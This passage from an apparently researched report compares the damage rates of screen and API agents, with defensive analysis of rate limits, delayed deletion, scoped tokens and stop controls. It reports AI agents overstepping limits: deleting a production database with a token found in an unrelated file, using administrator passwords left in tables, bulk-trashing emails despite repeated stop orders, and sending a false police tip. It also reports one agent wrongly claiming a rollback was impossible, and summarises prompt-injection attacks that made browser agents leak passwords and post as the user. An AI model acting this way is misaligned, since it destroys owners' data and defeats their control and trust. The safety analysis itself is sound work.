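| 2.5 seconds (waiting for the phone app only) | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.7 seconds (click and screenshot, no pauses) | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

A script that makes 50 changes a second finishes the 900 records in 18 seconds, and even the fastest single screen session would take 70 times as long. The argument from loading time therefore holds as a comparison with APIs, but it is much less reassuring for the firm. In an hour without supervision, today's agent would spoil about 95 of the 900 records. An agent that takes 2.5 seconds per step would spoil 720, and one that takes 0.7 seconds per step would spoil all of them.

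The number of steps is easier to reduce than the loading time. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out the shortest sequence of actions a person would need for each OSWorld task. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.6 actions on average, but an agent could do them in 5.9 groups, each based on a single screenshot. Grouping helps less in applications where most clicks open a new window or change the page, because the agent then needs a new screenshot. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 always sent its actions in groups. Buttons such as "select all" reduce the number of steps further.

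Sites' own restrictions can be stricter than either, because they can stop an agent altogether. A public shop may use CAPTCHAs and bot detection, but a firm has little reason to put these on an internal admin panel for its own staff, where an agent usually works through an employee's approved account. Reflex's rate limits don't cover the browser either. A firm that wants to limit the pace of screen agents therefore has to limit how much an account can change through its pages, counting all of that account's sessions together.

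## Large harm from a few slow actions on a screen

Limiting how much an account can change matters more than limiting how fast someone can click, because a single click can cause a very large change. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but ordered the sale of $444 billion, in under three minutes at a screen. An AI agent using the same screen could make the same mistake.

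Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether they are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute, and the main figures in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) match it. The PRA put the combined fine at £61.6 million.

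### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to offset part of Citigroup's resulting risk by selling the index's European shares. One of the tools for listing the shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the bank's order-entry program. The form had one field for the sale's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the program created a basket (a group of orders handled together) of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

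The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the program substituted a price of minus one, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The trader clicked "Execute" even though other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a warning window opened with 711 messages, showing only the first 18 without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader would have had to go through 40 screenfuls to read them all. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first without scrolling down. A final window showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

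A screen agent wouldn't necessarily have read the warnings more carefully. In Reflex's first test, the agent missed three of four reviews because it didn't scroll down to them.

| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept a few more orders | 7 | $7 billion |
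| The trading algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended orders that had begun to sell | 242 | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

### Where slowness helped

The trader's part was to type one number and click three times. At the 19 seconds per step that Reflex measured, a screen agent would take 76 seconds to do the same, about half as long as the trader. A rule allowing one click per minute would have delayed the sale slightly without changing its size.

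Slowness helped only at a later stage, after the orders reached the trading algorithm. The algorithm split each order into small pieces and scheduled them over the rest of the day, so in just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of what it had received. One of the controls that suspended orders was a kind of rate limit, triggered when orders went out faster than a set level. The FCA mentions 226 suspensions for message rate, so this control probably accounted for most of the 242 suspended orders. Both the schedule and the rate limit acted on orders leaving the bank for the exchanges, so they could limit the effects of a single click.

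Even at this reduced pace, the algorithm sold on average as much every 34 seconds as the trader had meant to sell in total. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A limit on the total value of the basket would have prevented all of this. The existing hard block applied only to individual share orders, with a limit of $2 billion each. The basket was more than 7,600 times too large, but it was split into 349 orders averaging $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total basket value since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concludes that even this limit, 69 times what the London trader intended to sell, would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the error.

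In the damage formula, this is a cap on *b*, measured here in dollars. The cap could be very loose because the mistake was so large, and it didn't require anyone to work out what the trader had meant.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

Within six seconds, the system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched for these alerts had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warning window appeared. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause, and did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own bank.

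A second team monitored the market through software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, after a risk report showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Cancelling took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30. It therefore took a little over 10 minutes to notice the mistake and another three and a half to stop the sale. At the sale's average pace, about $350 million was sold in those last three and a half minutes.

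In the earlier example, a firm's alarm goes off once 1 percent of its records are wrong, and we assumed that someone would respond. Citigroup's alarms went off almost at once, but the people who received them didn't connect them with the problem, so the bank noticed it no sooner. A slower sale would have given the bank more time, although the covering desk might have spent it looking for the cause elsewhere.

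### One click on a bulk button

A *bulk button* applies one action to many items, like a batch call to an API. Citigroup's program had several. Clicking "Override soft warnings" dismissed 646 warnings, and clicking "OK" released 291 orders. "Cancel all" would have discarded the entire basket.

People need these buttons because entering a routine basket of 349 share orders one at a time, at 38 seconds each, would have taken the trader three hours and 41 minutes. Bulk buttons also make it faster to stop, since the trader could cancel the whole basket at once instead of finding and cancelling each order while the other sell orders kept executing.

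Bulk controls can also make a screen agent faster than an API agent, though it is usually slower. In the example of wrong changes to 900 customers, the screen agent needed nine and a half hours and the API agent, with one call per record, needed 37 minutes. If the admin panel has a box that selects every customer and a button that applies a change to all of them, the screen agent can select, apply and confirm in 57 seconds, almost 40 times as fast as the API agent.

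Showing the number of affected items before the final click is useful, but it doesn't always prevent a mistake. Citigroup's last window displayed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". A cap on the number of items changed at once is more dependable. If the panel limited each change to 50 customers, the agent would need 18 rounds and about 17 minutes to change all 900. The owner could set a lower cap for deletions and delay them as a second safeguard.

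### A false police tip and 72 days

An action on a single item can also do harm, and its effects may be too small to set off an alarm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the false murder tip among cases in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the police department's public page for unsolved murders. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It had been told not to log in, enter personal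 data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip therefore went through the form that any member of the public would use. The case is evidence about how long it takes to notice an agent's action, but not about the speed of screen agents, because ABC News does not report whether the model clicked through the page or submitted the form with code.

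Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police system had flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such information. After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the automated testing that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

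Police called the delay unacceptable, and Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. These positions are compatible, because the spam filter stopped a false lead from reaching investigators but also kept it away from the people most likely to question it. If the tip had got through, investigators could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic knew that its model had sent anything.

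The action rate made no difference here because only the first action mattered. The harm from a single false statement depends on whether someone can withdraw it before anyone relies on it, which again depends on how soon someone notices it.

### Why an attacker may need only one message or payment

Claude Haiku 4.5 was not under an attacker's control. A hijacked agent can do more harm in a few actions, because the attacker can choose the most damaging ones available. An attacker would have a hijacked agent transfer the full balance, whereas an agent that misunderstands an invoice may pay slightly too much.

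A single message can be just as harmful if it contains a password. The attacker can then log in directly and run scripts, which work faster than the agent, and stopping the agent does not stop them. To end the attack, the owner also has to find out that the password leaked and change it.

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested attacks of this kind on four browser agents, including Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator. They placed malicious instructions on their own test website, in comments, advertisements and other content that outsiders can add to real sites. The agents visited the site while carrying out ordinary requests, such as summarising a page. Across the nine kinds of attack, agents posted in the user's name, leaked passwords, sent out local files, switched on cameras and reloaded pages endlessly. In repeated trials of Browser Use with several models, including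 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each attack succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of attempts.

Those models are old, and current ones may resist attacks better, but an attack still requires the same number of actions. Posting a password takes an agent a few steps, about as many as posting a harmless comment.

Shapira and colleagues discuss one possible defence, which is to limit how many actions an agent may take per task or within a period. They expect this to work particularly well against endless reloading and to reduce sustained abuse in general, but write that it "may not prevent a single high-impact action". That is their judgement rather than an experimental result, but it fits the attacks they demonstrated, because a limit that allows ordinary browsing also allows one harmful post.

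They also suggest estimating how complex a request is and giving the agent a matching allowance of actions. An agent that only has to summarise a page would get few, and the limit might interrupt it if it started posting comments or opening unrelated sites. But an honest agent may need a few extra actions to scroll or close a pop-up, and a hijacked agent can use those to post. Counting reading and posting separately would work better. A summary requires no posting, so the allowance for posts can be zero. The limit then works as a permission, blocking posts however slowly the agent acts.

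Asking the user before sensitive actions can also stop a single harmful step. Shapira and colleagues expect this to work best for unmistakable cases, such as switching on a camera, and less well when the harmful step looks like a natural part of the task.

### Harms that need many repetitions

Much of the damage an agent can do on a screen does require many actions. A spam campaign needs thousands of messages. To overwhelm a police tip line, someone has to send enough false reports to crowd out the real ones. Repeatedly reloading a website burdens it only if the requests arrive quickly or come from many agents. In such cases, slowness limits the damage as long as the agent has to handle items one at a time.

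The next table gives rough figures for one screen agent that takes 19 seconds per step. The numbers of steps are assumptions.

| Harm | Steps per item | Items in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling customer records on separate pages | 2 | 95 |
| Sending false reports through a web form | 3 | 63 |
| Sending spam one message at a time | 4 | 47 |

A script running 50 actions a second would complete 180,000 in the same hour if the service accepted them all. But the screen agent could spoil more than 160,000 records in the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the false tip.

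Slowness protects against more kinds of harm when designers limit the size of each action. Suppose a hijacked agent can reach a bank account that holds $50,000. Without a payment limit, it can transfer everything at once in five steps, which take 95 seconds. If the bank rejects any payment above $500, the agent has to make 100 transfers, which take more than two and a half hours. The owner might notice the first few in time to save most of the money, and a rate limit on payments would slow the agent further.

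This works for money, records and shares because they can be divided into small amounts. It doesn't work for a password, which the agent can give away in one short message. The owner has to keep the password out of the agent's reach, for example in the separate checkpoint that Bechard and colleagues recommend.

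## One API call that deleted a company's database

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms, had left a powerful access token in a file. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent found the token and used it to delete the company's live database with one API call. Railway, the cloud host that stored the database, gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it in its web dashboard, but did not let them undo one made through its API.

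### The deletion and the recovery

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a service's data. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation in the account. The agent then sent Railway a volumeDelete request from the command line, which took nine seconds to delete the volume holding the *production* database, the one customers were using.

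The deletion happened on 24 April, and Crane's post appeared on the 25th. These dates follow from the post, in which Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", called the day of writing a Saturday, and described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April as the date of the deletion.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports Crane's figure as a 30-hour outage, but the outage was probably shorter, because by then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again. The gaps in the data were still serious. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping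 the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing reports that the recovery took two days, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that it took about an hour. The shorter figure may cover only the restoration work, but the rental firms had to wait for the entire recovery.

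### What the founder, the agent and Railway say

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| | Crane | The agent's reply | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent deleted the volume | To fix the credential mismatch, on its own initiative | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | It misjudged what the task required |
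| The token | Railway gave no warning that it could delete volumes | Not mentioned | It had the widest of four levels of access, and Railway's page didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | Not mentioned | The call also deleted the backups' records, so they looked unavailable, but Railway had other copies offsite |

The agent's reply is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested, and Crane presents this as a confession. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in its context. The rules were in the agent's context, so it could list them regardless of what had led to the deletion.

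The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier, and this part of its reply does fit other evidence. The command that Crane and Railway both published specifies a volume but no environment, whereas Railway's code for dashboard deletions uses both. An agent could therefore have meant to delete a staging disk and deleted the production one, though that doesn't prove the model reasoned this way.

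Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can restrict what a token can access, and each is partly right. Crane complains that they can't. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, down to one environment, and that outside apps can use a separate login with permissions the user grants. The Daily WTF tried creating a project token and found that it still allows every operation within its environment, so a customer could limit where a token worked but not which operations it allowed.

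*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a written instruction isn't a boundary if the agent's tools and credentials still permit the forbidden action. PocketOS's agent had such instructions from both Cursor and the company's own project settings. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

### The same deletion on the dashboard

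Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same API call, volumeDelete. According to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, the database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location, and the customer deleted the wrong one.

A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard, where Railway queued the deletion and emailed the customer a link to reverse it. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and the API was dangerous for anyone who chose the wrong volume. Railway's staff knew about the difference between the two interfaces before PocketOS lost its data. Deletion through the API wasn't always permanent, since Railway later recovered PocketOS's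 database. The forum thread doesn't show whether Railway also recovered antjanlaban's data.

Suppose the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume by operating the dashboard instead of calling the API. It might have needed six steps to find the volume, delete it and confirm the change. At the 19 seconds per step that Reflex measured, this would have taken just under two minutes instead of nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's CEO within ten minutes, but either agent would have finished by then.

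| | API before the change | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to request the deletion | 9 seconds | About 2 minutes for a screen agent |
| Time before Railway destroys the data | None | 48 hours |
| Notice to the customer | None | Email with a link to restore the volume |

So the dashboard protected data through a delay that Railway had designed, which gave the owner 48 hours to undo a deletion however fast an agent clicked. The API had no such delay, so an agent would have destroyed the volume even if it had taken two minutes to make the call.

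### How the 48-hour delay works

Railway built the delay before the incident. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the mechanism with simplified code.

A deletion on the dashboard begins as a *staged change*, which has no effect until the user reviews and deploys it. Railway's server then checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, pass it. Two-factor authentication might have stopped a screen agent, which would have needed a code from someone's phone.

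If the checks succeed, the server starts a *workflow*, a background process that can wait for days and resume after a crash. The workflow sets a deletion time 48 hours ahead in the volume's record and emails the administrators. If a cancel signal arrives within those 48 hours, the workflow clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it starts another process that detaches the volume and destroys the data on the disk. An error during the wait also clears the deletion time, so the data stays in place.

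The server deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or if it lacks the user's identity or the number of the staged change. The old API call also deleted the volume immediately, whether it used this code path or another. A safer design would delay every deletion unless someone with the right authority asked for an immediate one.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave volumeDelete the same 48-hour delay. An employee confirmed the change to a customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced it on 1 May. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Abdelwahab says the general aim is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

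### Which remedies would have saved the data

| Remedy | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Limit of one API call per hour | None, because the first call deletes everything |
| 48-hour delayed deletion | All data recoverable after an outage |
| Token that works only in staging | Railway refuses the call |
| Token that can change only domains | Railway refuses the call, but it offered no such token |
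| Daily backup stored elsewhere | At most a day's data lost |

A rate limit would not have prevented the deletion, because it took only one call. At most, a strict limit that also counted harmless requests might have postponed it, if the agent had already used up its allowance. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a slower deletion, allegedly by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Someone could in principle have interrupted that one and kept some of the files, whereas PocketOS's volume was a single item and could not have been partly saved this way.

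Crane criticises Railway for having no "rate-limit or destructive-operation cooldown". A cooldown after each deletion would have protected only the next volume. The deleted volume would have survived if the cooldown had come between the request and the destruction of the data, which is the same as delayed deletion.

#### How long the delay has to be

An experiment with databases gives some evidence on how well an undo period works. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models routine tasks, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data, that contained traps. One of the nine database systems, Cassandra, automatically saves a copy of a table before emptying or deleting it. With these copies, the researchers could reverse the damage in 82 of the 83 trials in which an agent had destroyed protected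 data. In the remaining trial the agent had updated the data, and Cassandra doesn't save a copy before an update.

Another system, ClickHouse, keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, so they could always restore a deleted table. The founder of PocketOS took up to ten minutes to raise the alarm, so an eight-minute recovery period might already have ended.

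An undo period has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion and reverse it. Forty-eight hours is ample for a live database, because customers complain as soon as it disappears, but it may be too short for an archive. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon and nobody reads the warning email over the weekend, the data is permanently gone by Sunday afternoon, and the owner discovers the loss on Monday.

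#### Tokens the agent can find

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion without an outage. But PocketOS needed a token that could change domains, and if those domains belonged to production, even a token limited to production could have deleted the volume. In that case, the company would have needed a token restricted to particular operations.

Nobody had given the agent this token. Kaya and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving agents restricted accounts and leaving an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly to make a change the user had requested but their own account couldn't make. The models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and nearly all the uses came from one model, so the rate is weak evidence about other agents. Still, the trials show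 that restricting the agent's own account isn't enough, and that the owner also has to remove or narrow every other credential the agent can read.

Another option is to have agents test their changes on a copy of the production system, as Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, proposes in Latent Space's podcast episode *Railway* (2026). He considers it only a matter of time before an agent without such safeguards deletes a production database. Testing on a copy would help with planned changes, but an agent that finds a token and calls the API directly can still bypass the copy.

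#### Backups outside the agent's reach

A backup that PocketOS kept outside Railway limited the loss to three months of data. A daily outside backup would have limited it to a day. The company also had more recent backups on Railway, but the call that deleted the volume made them unavailable too.

Kaya and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment. Agents with the databases' default settings caused permanent loss in 392 trials, and in 215 of these they destroyed only a backup copy that was stored beside the original data. The instructions for one task made this likely, because the agent had to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In a separate test without agents, the researchers ran a fixed set of harmful commands on four databases. The minimum backups that the vendors recommend restored all the protected data, but the researchers had made these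 backups just before the damage, so there was no newer work to lose.

They also compare PocketOS with two earlier incidents. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database and told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In February 2026, an agent working for the course provider DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy. In both cases, as at PocketOS, the instructions didn't stop the agent, and the data survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Two of the three owners depended on a copy they didn't control and may not have known about.

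### Whether an API should ask for confirmation

Crane wants every destructive API call to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. The Daily WTF is sceptical, noting that most cloud providers don't require this because a caller with valid credentials presumably intended the action. It argues that customers should protect themselves by using tokens with narrow permissions and keeping them safe.

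APIs exist so that programs can work without a person present. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's customers had built automatic release systems on the assumption that a call runs once the program making it has identified itself. A script that removes a test system at three in the morning can't answer a text message to confirm the deletion. Requiring the volume's name would interfere less with these scripts, but it wouldn't stop an agent either, because the agent can look up the name.

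The objection is convincing against confirmations, but it doesn't apply to delayed deletion. The script sends the same request and can continue without waiting for a person, and the data is destroyed later. The exceptions are scripts that need the data gone immediately, for example to free up space.

The delay offers little protection if an agent can skip it. Railway's published workflow also accepts a signal that overrides the wait, and ClickHouse has an option that deletes a table without the recovery period. A hijacked agent with access to such a command could use it straight after the deletion. Requiring a person to confirm these commands makes more sense than requiring it for every deletion, because few scripts need to skip the delay.

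Abdelwahab writes that the problem can't happen again now that the API has the delay. That is true of this call, but an agent with the database's password could still connect and delete every record in the volume. Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't begin, because the volume itself would remain. In PostgreSQL, a popular database program, nobody can undo a completed deletion without an existing backup.

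### What the delay costs

If deletion is delayed by 48 hours, someone has to store the unwanted data in the meantime. A firm that creates and deletes a 100-gigabyte test volume every day would have about 200 gigabytes of unwanted data in storage at any time. This is cheap for one firm, but a host with millions of users has to decide who pays for the storage.

Delaying deletion can also conflict with privacy duties. European data protection law entitles people in many circumstances to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and organisations normally have a month to respond to a request. A 48-hour delay fits within that month, but a delay of several months, which would catch more mistakes, would be harder to justify. Hosts could use different periods for different data, but then customers would have to classify their data correctly.

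The delay doesn't prevent an outage either. Cancelling a deletion on Railway restores the volume through a new change, so the application presumably has no database until someone cancels. The rental firms would still have lost access to their bookings on Friday afternoon. But if Crane had used the restoration link within the ten minutes it took to contact Railway's CEO, the firms could have had their bookings back before customers arrived on Saturday morning.

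## Deletions that outran the person watching

PocketOS lost its database in a single call, so nobody could have interrupted the deletion partway. In two other incidents in 2026, agents deleted items one after another, so stopping them early would have saved the rest. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. A software developer didn't find out that an agent was deleting his project's files until it had finished.

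### An inbox agent that kept going

Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer (in her case a Mac mini) and takes instructions through chat apps. After trying it for weeks on a small test inbox, she asked it to check her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to.

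A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw replaces older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue believes her large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent may then have gone back to what it did with the test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). This explanation is plausible but unproven. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and she later wrote that she might have missed something.

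The agent worked through the command line and posted its commands in the chat as it ran them. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post on his blog with a description of her screenshot. One command searched the inbox for up to 20 results. In a comment in another, the agent described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. A later comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

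At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she ran to the Mac mini and stopped the deletion by killing all the processes on it.

Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, in The Daily Star, quotes the agent admitting that it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived messages stay in the account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days. Yue could probably have restored most of them, but these articles don't mention whether she did.

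### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw had a stop command that worked from a phone, but Yue's messages didn't trigger it. The program recognised "/stop" and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), but only when the word was the whole message. This list appears in the code that OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced soon afterwards. If Yue's version had the same list, OpenClaw treated all her messages as ordinary conversation, whereas "stop" by itself should have ended the run.

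Without the whole-message rule, a request to stop a newsletter might shut down the agent. But the rule also requires an alarmed user to remember the exact wording. The developers added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) a day or two after Yue's post add "do not do that". All three of her orders would now work. The old code supports her account because it explains the failure without relying on her memory or the agent's own explanation.

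An ordinary message may also have to wait. In February, OpenClaw apparently held new messages by default until the current run ended. *Steering queue*, in OpenClaw's current manual, describes a newer default that delivers a message during the run but doesn't interrupt a command in progress. Suppose the agent has requested ten deletion commands, to run one at a time, and a message arrives during the third. The third command finishes, OpenClaw skips the other seven, and the model then reads the message. If the ten commands run in parallel, all of them finish before the model reads the message. If a single command loops through the whole inbox, the message waits until the inbox is empty.

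Even when the message arrives, the model has to interpret it correctly and act on it. The manual warns that a plain-language request to stop doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. The stop command uses a separate route and reports what happened. OpenClaw's *Command queue* also describes an optional setting in which any new message aborts the current run.

A screen agent that takes one action per screenshot returns to the model after every click. At the 19 seconds per step that Reflex measured, the program running the agent could deliver a waiting message to the model about three times a minute. A script might not return to the model until it has finished the job.

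### What a working stop needs

A dependable way to stop an agent doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to stop. One such way is to kill the agent's process. Yue killed every process on the Mac mini, which ended the deletion because her agent ran its commands there. Killing the agent alone may not be enough, because commands it has started in the background can keep running. For example, the "Send now" link on OpenClaw's chat page can interrupt the agent while it waits for a background command, but the command continues.

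The other way is to revoke the agent's access token. The mail service then refuses further requests from any machine, and the owner can revoke the token from a phone. Yue could presumably have removed OpenClaw's access in her Google account settings. But some services keep accepting a token until it expires, and revocation can't stop a batch call that the server has already accepted. It also doesn't protect files on the agent's own computer, where only killing the process helps.

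Owners need to give each agent its own token, so that they can revoke it without cutting off other programs. They also need to test the stop on a running job, because weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox don't show whether the stop works.

Yue's task only required the agent to make suggestions, so it didn't need permission to delete anything. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted any emails even if it had lost the same instruction.

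### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The other incident became public in September 2026 and involved Claude Code on a Windows computer. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and ten of eleven repair tasks had gone well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last task was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes without affecting the working files.

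*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk.

Suppose the mirror contains a junction called "prices" that leads to the "prices" folder in the working project. Opening the junction shows the project's files, and deleting a file there deletes the original. A safe clean-up script checks whether each folder is a junction and, if it is, removes only the link. The agent's script left the links in place and deleted the files they led to.

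The script logged 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's analysis, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the working project. The script deleted working files at about 468 per second, more than nine times the rate of the earlier examples' loop, which made 50 calls a second. A script that deletes local files doesn't have to wait for replies over a network.

The script had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The developer could have noticed sooner only by watching the log or the folders. Even someone who spotted the problem after ten seconds and took another ten to kill the script would have lost about 9,400 files.

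The best chance to prevent the loss came before the script ran. A trial run that only counted files would have found 55,550 to delete, although the old mirror held only 7,332. If the script had stopped after 7,332 deletions, at least 40,886 working files would have survived. Antipov also points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files commands can reach, doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

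The script also damaged the hidden folder inside the project where Git, the program that recorded earlier versions, stores them. Git could still list thousands of file names because its index survived, but the contents needed to restore those files were gone. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows' shadow copies (automatic snapshots), but no account reports that the developer recovered anything. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

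Other users have discovered deletions late. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone reports that they asked the Codex coding agent to delete unnecessary files from a project and it began deleting the whole C: drive instead. The user noticed only when error messages appeared for files the agent wasn't permitted to delete, and put the loss at 700 gigabytes.

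A slow deletion can also go unnoticed. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent admitting that a command that deleted an application's source code had been running for more than 16 minutes. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, for the same reason as the PocketOS agent's confession. If the figure is right, though, there was time to intervene and nobody knew it was needed.

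### Both deletions in the damage formula

The table applies the formula to both cases. The rate for Yue's inbox assumes that the agent removed 200 emails in four minutes. Her screenshot covers three minutes of messages, and she then had to reach the computer, but the exact start and end of the deletion are unknown.

| | Yue's inbox | The developer's project |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | More than 200 emails | 48,218 files |
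| Rate of damage (*b × r*) | About 50 a minute | 468 a second |
| Time to notice (*Tn*) | Unknown, probably short | Longer than the deletion itself |
| Time to stop (*Ts*) | At least 3 minutes | None, since the script had finished |
| Reach (*S*) | Probably all the older emails not on the keep list | The 48,218 files |
| Share recoverable (*u*) | Probably close to 1 | Apparently close to 0 |
| **Estimate:** items a screen agent would remove in the same time | 13 emails | 5 files |

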